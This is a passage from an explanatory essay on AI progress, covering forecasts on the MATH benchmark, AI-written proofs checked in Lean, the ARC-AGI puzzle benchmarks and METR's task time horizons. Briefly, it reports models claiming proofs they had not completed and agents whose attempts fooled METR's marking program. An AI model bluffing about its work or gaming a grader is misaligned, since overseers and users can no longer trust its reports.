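If r is 0.5 and bad news about the current method cuts q from 0.8 to 0.2, the chance of continued progress falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The news matters, but much less than if r were zero, when the chance would fall from 0.8 to 0.2.

In November 2024 there was good evidence that r was well above zero. The Bloomberg and Reuters stories both described o1, and Reuters reported that Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind were working on versions of the same technique. Altman was evasive about Orion when he said "There is no wall", but he was right about the field. The people who had simply extended the old curve were also partly wrong, because they expected bigger models to keep progress going, and it continued largely for another reason.

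Several very rich companies were looking for a replacement this time and found one, but there is no guarantee they will find the next. Reasoning models have their own weaknesses, since they are expensive and need tasks whose results can be checked. If those weaknesses start to slow progress, the sign to look for is another method that already works in the laboratories, even if it is still slow and expensive, as o1 was in the autumn of 2024.

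## Mathematics: from missed forecasts on competition problems to proofs of open conjectures

Mathematics suits reasoning models because a program can check many of its answers. It is also one of the few fields where people forecast, for money, how fast AI would improve. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's performance on four benchmarks for June of each year from 2022 to 2025. His research group had built one of the benchmarks, MATH.

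MATH is a benchmark of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. Each has a short final answer, such as a number or a formula. A program checks the model's answer against the correct one and gives no credit for reasoning. The best model in August 2021 scored 6.9 per cent, and Steinhardt thought most people would score below 50 per cent. When his group released the benchmark, somebody told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do.

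### A forecast that missed by a factor of four

Steinhardt found his forecasters through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 took part. Each benchmark carried $5,000 in prizes, or about $80 a head, and the forecasters gave a range of probabilities as well as a best guess. June 2022 turned out like this:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
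| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (multiple-choice exams in many subjects) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in video) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (classifying images that someone has altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results on MATH and MMLU fell outside the forecasters' 90 per cent ranges. Steinhardt (2022) said in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?* that progress on MATH had been much faster than predicted.

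Bad luck made the miss look worse, because Google published the MATH score on the day the question closed. The score came from Minerva, a Google language model with extra training on scientific text. The prizes were also small, and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 for a prediction without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that models would do better than 50.3 per cent by 2026, and models reached that level four years early.

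A score that beats a forecast is stronger evidence than a score that merely rises, because almost everyone expects some rise. The effect of a result on someone who is weighing two views depends on how probable each view made it:

new odds = old odds × P(result if progress is fast) / P(result if progress is slow).

Suppose a person thinks the fast and slow views are equally likely, and both gave an 80 per cent chance of some improvement on MATH. An improvement should not change this person's mind, because the ratio of the two chances is 1. But if a score above 50 per cent had a 20 per cent chance on the fast view and a 2 per cent chance on the slow one, such a score should move the odds to 10 to 1 in favour of the fast view. These figures are invented, but forecasts made in advance are a rough guide to the real probabilities, and they stop people from saying afterwards that they had expected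 the result all along.

AI does not always exceed forecasts. Models did worse than predicted on the altered images, which worried Steinhardt because it suggested that AI's abilities were growing faster than its reliability under attack. Forecasters also became more accurate. Epoch AI reported that the median forecast for the end of 2025 on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard problems with checkable answers, was 40 per cent, and the best model scored 40.7 per cent. On SWE-bench Verified, forecasters predicted 88 per cent, but the result was 80.9 per cent.

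MATH is no longer a hard test for the best models. In 2021 the forecasters expected a score of 52 per cent by June 2025. In January 2025, DeepSeek's R1 scored 97.3 per cent on a sample of 500 MATH problems.

### Right answers without proofs

A model can reach the right number by bad reasoning, and MATH cannot detect this. Research mathematics requires proofs, in which every step has to hold. "Proof or Bluff?", published in March 2025 by researchers mostly at ETH Zurich, tested whether the reasoning models of the time could write proofs. The researchers used the six problems from that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad almost as soon as the organisers released them, so the solutions could not have been in the training data. Each model tried each problem four times. Judges with olympiad experience marked each attempt by hand out of seven points, as they would a student's.

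Every model in the first version of the study averaged less than 5 per cent, or about two points out of 42. The models skipped the hard step by calling it trivial, or checked a few small cases and asserted that the pattern held. They also nearly always claimed to have solved the problem. The researchers later added Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had released that week, and it scored about 25 per cent. Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis took the study as a sign that reports of language models mastering mathematics were greatly exaggerated, which was a fair assessment of the models publicly available at the time.

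Four months later, an experimental OpenAI model and an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think each scored 35 out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the minimum for a gold medal. About 11 per cent of the human contestants scored that high. Both models wrote their proofs in ordinary English within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours, and both solved every problem except the sixth. The IMO's own coordinators marked Google's proofs. OpenAI picked three former medallists to mark its proofs, which made the marking less independent, though all three had to agree on each score.

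The "Proof or Bluff?" team gave the same IMO problems to models already on sale, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13 points, short of the 19 needed for a bronze medal. An easier exam or more lenient marking therefore does not explain the jump. The experimental models differed mainly in how they were trained and how long they could work. Google said it had used more training data on multi-step reasoning and proofs, given the model good worked solutions and general tips, and had it explore several approaches in parallel. OpenAI credited general improvements in reinforcement learning and more computation per answer. Neither company disclosed how much computation it used.

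Part of the earlier weakness came from the way people ran the models. Soon after the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve the same five problems if a program made it repeatedly review and correct its drafts. "Proof or Bluff?" had measured how well the models did when asked once, which is a lower bound on their ability.

In mid-2022, after the surprise on MATH, users of the forecasting site Metaculus cut their estimate of the time until an AI would win a gold medal from about ten years to about seven, but it took three years.

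### From olympiads to open problems

Unlike an olympiad problem, which a gifted teenager can solve in an afternoon, an open problem has no known solution that a model could have memorised. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. OpenAI said this was the first time AI had by itself solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. It was a general-purpose model, not trained specifically for mathematics. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper.

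OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed, covering fields from high-dimensional geometry to coding theory. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results with a brief announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026), a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost every one of them.

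Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed that release in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to the model and counted 63 per cent of the 372 results as full solutions, which is about 234, or 6 per cent of the problems posed. Within four days the company withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Each result took about three hours of computation, which they very roughly estimate cost $100 to $1,000.

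A 6 per cent success rate on these open problems is remarkable because people had already tried to solve them, though it would be poor on a benchmark. The model still failed on most of a long list, which is a reason for caution about any single success reported in the news.

### The local smoothing conjecture

On 26 October OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge posed in 1991. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026), an exposition by a specialist who had worked on related problems, describes the conjecture as a problem long regarded as one of the most important and difficult in harmonic analysis, the study of how waves combine.

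A large ring-shaped ripple can travel inwards and pile up at the centre, where it briefly becomes far taller than it was at the start. Sogge conjectured that such extreme focusing never lasts long, so that a wave averaged over a stretch of time is hardly more concentrated than it was initially.

A rough calculation shows the idea. Take a ripple on a flat surface that forms a ring of radius 1, height 1 and thickness 1/N. When the ring has shrunk to radius r, its energy sits on a shorter circumference and its height has grown to about 1/√r. To measure concentration, analysts raise the height at each point to a power, here the fourth, add up over the whole surface and take the fourth root, so that tall spikes count for much more than low swells. Leaving out constants, the sum for the ring is

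height⁴ × area = (1/r²) × (r/N) = 1/(rN).

At the start, r = 1 and the sum is 1/N. At the moment of focus, r is about 1/N and the sum is 1, so it has grown N-fold. For N = 10,000, the fourth root of the sum has grown tenfold. But the ring is that small for only about a ten-thousandth of the way in. Averaged over the whole way, the sum is (ln N)/N, which is about 9.2 times its starting value. The fourth root of 9.2 is 1.7, so the focusing is less than twofold on average.

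The ring is an easy case. The conjecture covers every possible wave, including one made of countless narrow beams that cross at many places and times. For waves on a surface, it states that for any ε > 0, however small, there is a constant C such that

average concentration ≤ C × N^ε × starting concentration,

where 1/N is the size of the wave's finest ripples. In n dimensions the power is 2n/(n − 1) instead of 4.

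Because the conjecture covers crossing beams, it bears on other famous problems. In the early twentieth century Sōichi Kakeya asked how small an area a pencil can sweep while it turns to point in every direction. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that a complicated series of turns covers no area at all. The modern version gives the pencil some thickness and lets it turn in three or more dimensions. Narrow beams of a wave behave like such pencils. If they could overlap too tightly, the wave would stay concentrated for too long. *The Work of Hong Wang* (2026) explains that local smoothing implies the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, which implies the restriction conjecture, which implies Kakeya's. The proof of local smoothing therefore settled all four problems in every dimension.

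Human mathematicians had needed decades for the lowest-dimensional cases. An early method worked on flat surfaces only for powers above 74, far from the critical power of 4. *A sharp square function estimate for the cone in ℝ³* (Guth, Wang and Zhang, 2020) proved the conjecture for waves on a surface. In 2025 Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved Kakeya's conjecture in three dimensions, a result that also drew wide attention.

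OpenAI's models approached the general case in stages. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026) cites an OpenAI manuscript, dated 24 September, on waves in three dimensions. The proof for all dimensions followed on 18 October, and its key was a new auxiliary differential equation, according to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (杨, 2026), a news report that relays the company's account. The model had to invent that equation because it does not appear in Sogge's question.

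### How Lean confirms a proof

OpenAI had a second version of the proof one day later, written in Lean, the proof-checking language that also certified the Riemann hypothesis. Checking works in four steps:

1. The author defines every object in Lean's language, down to what counts as a wave and how to measure its concentration.
2. The author states the theorem exactly, including which constants may depend on what.
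3. The author writes the proof as code. In these cases the author was an AI model.
4. A small program at Lean's core checks that each step follows from the definitions, from earlier theorems or from a few basic axioms. Lean flags any theorem whose proof still has a gap.

The program's verdict does not depend on how persuasive the text is or who wrote it, so the bluffing seen in the models of March 2025 would fail at the fourth step. But the program cannot check whether the first two steps express what people meant. If a faulty definition allowed only waves of height zero, Lean would accept a valid proof of a worthless theorem. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) makes this point about another of OpenAI's proofs. People therefore still have to read the definitions and the statement, but these are usually much shorter than the proof.

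Translating proofs into Lean used to take experts years, and AI was bad at it until recently. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* recounts that a Meta paper of May 2026, which claimed to have translated 26 textbooks, was full of errors. In September Anthropic's agents translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts accepted the result. By November the company could do it in 30 hours. While translating the classification of finite simple groups, agents from the startup Axiom Math found 96 minor, correctable errors in 47 published papers. At least in this respect, AI's proofs now meet a stricter standard than much of the human literature.

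### Three more results from the same autumn

The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis came out on the same day as the local smoothing proof. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of three-part conditions. Trying every choice takes 2ⁿ steps. Faster methods exist, but the hypothesis held that the exponent must grow in proportion to n for any method. Hundreds of papers had relied on this hypothesis, which OpenAI's system proved false. The result does not make 3-SAT easy, and it leaves open whether P equals NP. Anthropic also published its own refutation. An internal Claude model had found that refutation's central algorithm without human input.

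The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, followed in November. Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic conjecture open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is that no short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant that students learn to calculate for a table of numbers. Lean has checked all three proofs. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow called VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in his field, for now.

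### Is mathematics a special case?

Marcus (2026) replied to the October release a day later in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*. He wrote that the new system might be a real step towards AGI, or might just be clever use of Lean and artificial training data "in a verifiable domain with no generality whatsoever". He complained that OpenAI had explained neither the model's design nor its training, and that outsiders knew nothing about its failure rate. Leech and colleagues soon supplied a rough failure rate, but his other complaints stand. OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of the results.

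Mathematics is unusually easy to verify, which surely explains much of the speed of progress, but the problems are still hard. If a proof has 100 steps and there are ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidate proofs. The proof checker Lean can check whether a step is valid, but not whether it leads anywhere. People had the same logic for the 35 years that the local smoothing conjecture stayed open. A model that succeeds with a few hundred dollars of computation must be good at picking promising steps, and no checker can do that for it while it searches.

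The models also did not always have a proof checker. The olympiad proofs of 2025 and the disproof of Erdős's conjecture were written in ordinary language for human judges, and most of the results of 6 October had no complete Lean proof when OpenAI released them. Marcus's narrow explanation, that the success comes mostly from Lean, fits these cases badly. His broader point about verifiable training still stands, since a model may learn to reason well from problems with checkable answers and then use that skill on proofs that only people can judge.

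A different reply is that people still choose the problems. Sogge posed the local smoothing conjecture, and OpenAI drew up the list of 4,000. After a group of mathematicians tested AI on questions from their own unpublished research in February, Anthropic (2026) concluded that evaluation would have to move from solving problems to working out which ones are worth solving. Nothing from the autumn shows that a model can open up a new field or recognise a fruitful question that nobody has asked. The auxiliary equation in the local smoothing proof is a partial exception, because finding it meant choosing a useful smaller problem on the way to a given goal. This limit offers little reassurance about danger, because people can give a model a harmful goal as easily as a conjecture.

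The hardest objection to answer is that success in mathematics may not carry over to other sciences, and OpenAI's own releases illustrate the difficulty. Its announcement of 26 October, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, also contained a result on the foundations of particle physics. The company had no Lean proof of that result, so it had to ask a group of physicists to vet it. In biology, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026) describes thousands of agents that analysed data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes and proposed possible mechanisms for scientists to test. The laboratory work needed to show whether any of them is right can take months, and an AI system cannot learn from the outcome until somebody has done that work.

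Results in mathematics plainly refute one of the five stagnation claims, that there is no progress. In five years the best models went from failing school competition problems to proving conjectures that experts had been unable to prove. The benchmark claim also fails here, because open conjectures are not benchmarks. They have no answer key for developers to train on, and mathematicians cared about them long before language models existed.

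Diminishing returns are harder to judge. The cost per result is low, but OpenAI has not said what it cost to train the model, so nobody outside the company can compare the gains with the money spent. The missing-ingredient claim has been refuted where it held that current methods could not produce rigorous reasoning or original proofs. The claim that they lack judgement on questions whose answers cannot be checked quickly is still open, and more theorems will not settle it. As for the economic claim, a proof that waves cannot stay focused for long has very little commercial value.

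## ARC-AGI: puzzles designed to resist scaling

Proving theorems takes knowledge as well as reasoning, and language models learn from a great deal of published mathematics. A critic can therefore credit AI's proofs partly to stored knowledge. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) proposed a test on which such knowledge should help very little. The test is a set of coloured-grid puzzles, originally called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and now called ARC-AGI.

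### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. A chess program needs no such ability, because its developers can "buy" the skill with built-in knowledge or unlimited training data. He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

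intelligence ≈ skill gained on unfamiliar tasks / (built-in knowledge + experience).

The full definition also gives more credit for tasks that are less like anything the learner has seen before. If two learners start with the same knowledge, one might learn to solve 80 per cent of a new kind of problem after three examples and the other after three million. They are then equally skilled at it, but by this definition the first is much more intelligent.

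Chollet says that a test of intelligence in this sense should be impossible to practise for, so neither the AI system nor its developers should know the tasks beforehand. The tasks should also require only knowledge that people have from birth or soon after, such as an understanding that objects persist and that some things pursue goals, and a basic grasp of small numbers and simple shapes.

Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, about three on average, in which one hidden rule turns the input into the output. The solver then gets a new input and has to draw the output. In one of Chollet's puzzles, a red shape moves towards a blue one. A version cut down to a single row might look like this, with R for red, B for blue and dots for empty squares:

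| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | R · · · B | · · · R B |
| Example 2 | B · · R · | B R · · · |

After example 1, the rule might be that red moves three squares to the right, always ends up in the fourth square, or slides until it touches blue. Example 2 rules out the first two. If the test grid has five rows and five columns, with red at the top of a column and blue at the bottom, someone who has understood the rule will slide red down until it touches blue, even though neither example contained a vertical move. A random guess would almost certainly fail, because every square has to be right and ten colours allow 10²⁵ different grids of that size.

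Chollet made 1,000 such puzzles and kept 200 of them private. He reported that a typical person could solve most of the evaluation puzzles without training.

### "AGI progress has stalled"

Language models could solve almost none of the puzzles. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 per cent in 2024. Programs built specially for the puzzles did better, but the best score rose only from 20 per cent in 2019 to 34 per cent by June 2024.

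That month Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched a competition with more than $1 million in prizes. ARC Prize (2024) announced it with the words "AGI progress has stalled. New ideas are needed." The announcement argued that language models memorise patterns of reasoning and apply them to similar cases rather than really reasoning, and that more scale would not teach them new skills. It also said that progress on ARC-AGI was slowing down, and that AI needed a new architecture or algorithm that would let it learn while working on a problem.

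This combines two of the stagnation claims, that there was no progress (at least towards general intelligence) and that an ingredient was missing. ARC Prize also complained that regulators were considering obstacles to frontier research because they wrongly assumed that AGI was imminent. When California's governor vetoed SB-1047, an AI safety bill, that autumn, ARC Prize approved of his reasons in a post.

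ARC Prize's *3-Month Update* (2024) describes the competition as starting from the hypothesis that AGI needs new ideas. To its credit, the organisation offered $1 million to anyone who proved that hypothesis wrong.

### Five years, one year, five months

On 20 December 2024, six months after the launch, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent on 100 unpublished puzzles, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computation. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) called this a genuine breakthrough and said everyone's intuitions about AI would have to change.

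The cheaper run cost about $26 per puzzle and the full-strength run about $4,560, at the list prices ARC Prize now uses, which are higher than its earlier estimates. People had solved the puzzles for about $5 each. The extra computation raised the chance of a right answer only from about 75% to about 88%.

ARC Prize saw o3 as confirmation that AI had needed a new idea, since making GPT-4 bigger could not have produced such results. That is a fair reading, and ARC Prize had been right about the limits of scaling language models as they were. But its claim that progress had "stalled" suggested a long wait, and o3's results came six months later. The slow progress before o3 was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because scores between 0 and 5 per cent lie on the flat bottom of the S-curve.

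ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of puzzles in the same format, came out on 24 March 2025. In May, Chollet and colleagues reported that o3 scored 3 per cent, though this was a different version from the one tested the previous December. In December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 37.6 per cent at $2.20 per puzzle, and the best competition entry reached 24 per cent at 20 cents. The Decoder reported that the benchmark was effectively saturated by March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent in November, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz.

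The competition's entrants, who have to work offline on limited hardware, also caught up. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams scored above 85 per cent on the private puzzles and that the winner scored 91.25 per cent.

ARC-AGI-3 followed on 25 March 2026 and replaced the grids with small video games that come without instructions. A player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the score depends on how many actions the player needs on each level compared with people seeing the game for the first time. Wasted moves therefore lower the score, and the action count serves as a measure of what Chollet calls "experience". At launch, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent.

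In September GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with software suited to OpenAI's models. ARC Prize admits in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even when AI could finish the games. Instead, Astra needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96 per cent of levels.

The first version lasted about five years, the second about one year, and the third about five months. The times got shorter partly because more people were trying to beat the tests. The competition had 1,455 teams in 2025 and 8,466 in 2026. The five-month figure also depends on how the test is run.

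### What the model may remember between moves

A model doesn't play a game by itself. A program called a harness shows it the screen, passes on its moves and decides how much of the past it gets to see. ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses:

| Date (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best model at launch | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
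| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

The standard harness is the same for every company's models. A model can carry forward notes it writes, but it loses its private reasoning after each move. The provider adapter instead uses the memory features that a company built for its own models. For OpenAI's models, the adapter keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets too long.

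OpenAI had pressed for this change. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), it complained that GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out each game afresh at every move and that the official harness dropped the oldest part of a long history. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's logs that the average human tester would have scored 48 per cent. Human testers had solved every game between them, but not every tester had solved them all, so a model at 38 per cent was much closer to an ordinary player than the scale suggests.

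ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison needs one set-up without any company's special settings, according to The Decoder. By September it had decided to publish both scores, though it still thinks a true AGI should succeed with the standard harness.

The adapter's score is the better guide to what people can do with the model, because OpenAI's products use the same memory features. The adapter contains no information about the games, and human players also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. The standard score measures a narrower but real skill, which is whether a model can identify what it will need later and write it down. GPT-6.2 Astra still loses 30 points there. Even the standard score, though, has risen from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in the eight months since March.

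### Did developers supply the missing ability, or train for the test?

One reading of this record is that critics keep naming an ability AI lacks and developers keep adding it within months. In 2024 critics named the ability to adapt to a new problem, and o3 had a good deal of it by December. In March 2026 they named exploring, setting goals and planning in an unfamiliar world, which developers had added by September.

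While playing, Astra kept notes in a compact algebra, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a sequence of changes to two moving parts. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, found this extraordinarily vindicating, since he had campaigned for symbolic models of the world for nearly a decade. He added that nobody knows how robust the ability is and that he expected plenty of trouble on open-ended real-world tasks. But as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, Astra invented the notation while it played, which is a difficulty for the view that symbolic models have to be built in by hand.

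On the other reading, ARC-AGI fell because laboratories aimed at it, and the low scores on each new version show that the ability was never general. There is good evidence of aiming. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the o3 of December 2024 on three quarters of the public training puzzles. In 2025 ARC Prize noticed models that correctly matched the puzzles' symbols to their usual colours when nobody had mentioned colours, which suggests that they had met ARC puzzles in training. The Decoder attributed the benchmark's fall to the laboratories' "relentless optimization machinery", and reported an observer's complaint that a system built by the company Poetiq was specific to ARC puzzles. (Poetiq replied that the broader system behind it was designed for general use.)

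The puzzles may also be a narrower test than their name implies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI could end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The most striking evidence is a tiny model from the 2026 competition. Faisal reports that it had 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), was trained from scratch, and scored 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. Opus 4.5, which can write software and discuss law, had scored 37.6 per cent a year earlier. The two scores may come from different puzzles, but a network that small can hardly owe its result to general intelligence.

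The speed of the rise points the same way. Between May 2025 and November 2026, the odds of a right answer on ARC-AGI-2 went from 1 in 32 against the best models to 23 to 1 in their favour. On the log-odds scale that Gundlach and colleagues used, that is about 4.4 a year, compared with 2.6 for competition mathematics, the fastest of their three tests. If general ability were all that was improving, one would not expect one family of puzzles to pull so far ahead. (It could still happen if the puzzles all depend on a single ability that arrived suddenly.)

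But targeting the benchmark cannot fully explain the progress, because ARC-AGI had already resisted systems designed to beat it, according to the 2024 announcement. The methods had to change before the effort succeeded. Training on the published puzzles also doesn't reveal the hidden ones, because each has its own rule. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes competition entries that scored 87.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Nobody trained the underlying model on the test games. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component, which does not fit very well with the idea that AI is missing one ingredient.

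ARC Prize designs each version of ARC-AGI to be easy for people and hard for the AI of the day, so even the best models are bound to score low at first. A low score is useful evidence that such tasks still exist, but it does not show that progress on the previous version brought no general ability. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, yet OpenAI reports that in the same period it solved a long-standing open problem in mathematics and completed a randomised challenge in a computer game released after its training data ended.

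The optimists about progress are right that current methods could produce these abilities, but a high score doesn't show how far the abilities extend, as the sceptics point out. Outsiders can't settle the matter from the scores. Chollet defines intelligence as skill divided by knowledge and experience, and the moves a model makes inside a game are only the last and smallest part of its experience. No laboratory has published how much ARC-like material its models practised on.

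### A test that nobody had practised for

ARC Prize no longer describes progress as stalled. In September 2026, in a post that Chollet reviewed, it called Astra "a noticeable step-function change" in what frontier models can do and a meaningful step towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra is AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. It notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, is due in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on what the organisers call the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require a new idea and not just applying known ones.

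Chollet's standard for AGI has stayed much the same since o3, when ARC Prize wrote that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that standard, whether people can still create such tasks matters more than the fact that each version of ARC-AGI lasts less time than the last.

The opening score on ARC-AGI-4 will not show whether models have a general ability or have been trained for particular formats if the organisers again choose tasks that today's models fail. A better experiment would give a model already on sale a new kind of puzzle whose format its developers had never seen. The puzzle-makers would choose puzzles only because untrained people find them easy, without checking whether AI fails them. If the model did about as well as those people at the first attempt, the ability would be general, at least across puzzles.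 If it scored near zero, and its successor scored 90 per cent after the format became public, the skill would have come from the laboratories' work on that format.

*PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a model that has solved an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle can reuse the rule in closely related problems. For example, a person who understands that red slides until it touches blue can also work out where red must have started, or spot a picture in which it stopped too soon. If a model draws the right grid but fails these questions, it found the answer without learning the skill.

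## How long a task AI can finish: METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can finish, counted in the time a skilled person would need. This gives one long record of progress, which the three versions of ARC-AGI do not, because their scores cannot go above 100 per cent and start again near zero with each new version. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which METR expects it to succeed half the time. That horizon was about four minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and had reached about a working week for the best models by the autumn of 2026.

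This record has become a large part of the public case for worry. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that the New York Times compared METR's chart to Moore's law, the repeated doubling over decades of the number of transistors on a chip. They also say the chart helped prompt calls to slow AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders.

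### From timed people to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take a person anything from a few seconds to about 30 hours. Each comes with written instructions and a program that marks the result.
2. METR pays professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can. A typical task gets about four attempts, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 1 hour and 4 hours is 2 hours.) If there are no reliable times, METR uses an expert's estimate.
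3. An AI agent gets the same instructions and makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for attempts that fooled the marking program and correct their scores.
4. A statistical program fits a logistic curve that links the agent's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
5. The 50 per cent horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses one half.

The curve has the form

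ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t),

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time in hours. The constant α reflects the agent's ability, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. At p = ½ the left side is zero, so the horizon is

h = 2^(α/β).

For a small invented example, take five tasks of each of five lengths. With six attempts at each task, the agent makes 30 attempts per length:

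| Human time | Successes out of 30 | Successes on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 23 | 24 |
| 1 hour | 22 | 20 |
| 2 hours | 15 | 15 |
| 4 hours | 8 | 10 |
| 8 hours | 7 | 6 |

The best fit is the curve that makes these successes and failures most probable. Here it has α = 0.69 and β = 0.69, so the horizon is 2¹, or 2 hours. With this β, the odds of success halve whenever the task doubles in length. They are 4 to 1 at 30 minutes, 2 to 1 at an hour and even at 2 hours. The agent's 80 per cent horizon is therefore only 30 minutes.

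The logistic curve is just a convenient choice. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied the same method to a well-known collection of mathematical programming problems, and also tried a curve in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the time a human needs. Both curves gave nearly the same ranking of models and roughly the same time horizons.

The horizon comes from the steep middle of the curve, so it avoids the flattening that makes ordinary scores misleading. This only works while METR has enough tasks that the best models fail. Once a model solves nearly all of them, its curve crosses 50% success at a task length beyond the data, so the horizon becomes a guess.

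### What a two-hour horizon means

A horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

A model's chance of success varies among tasks of the same length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a 50 per cent chance on every two-hour task. METR looked at how GPT-5, whose horizon it then put at 2 hours 17 minutes, did on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours. The model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across METR's data. When a model tried a task several times, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83 per cent of cases, compared with about 60 per cent expected if the attempts had been independent. Users would do better to learn which tasks such a model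 can do than to keep retrying the ones it fails.

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that a freelancer or new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time. The tasks are also tidier than most work, since a program can grade them and nobody has to consult a colleague. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, but the time horizons themselves were very different. In some fields the measure hardly works. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video-understanding tasks where the time people needed had little to do with whether AI succeeded.

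### Three versions of the trend

METR published the first version in March 2025, with 170 tasks. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. That summer, the AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days over the long run. He concluded that progress was probably somewhat faster than before, but not much.

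METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* followed in January 2026 with 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. On this set, the horizon had doubled every 131 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023, with a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

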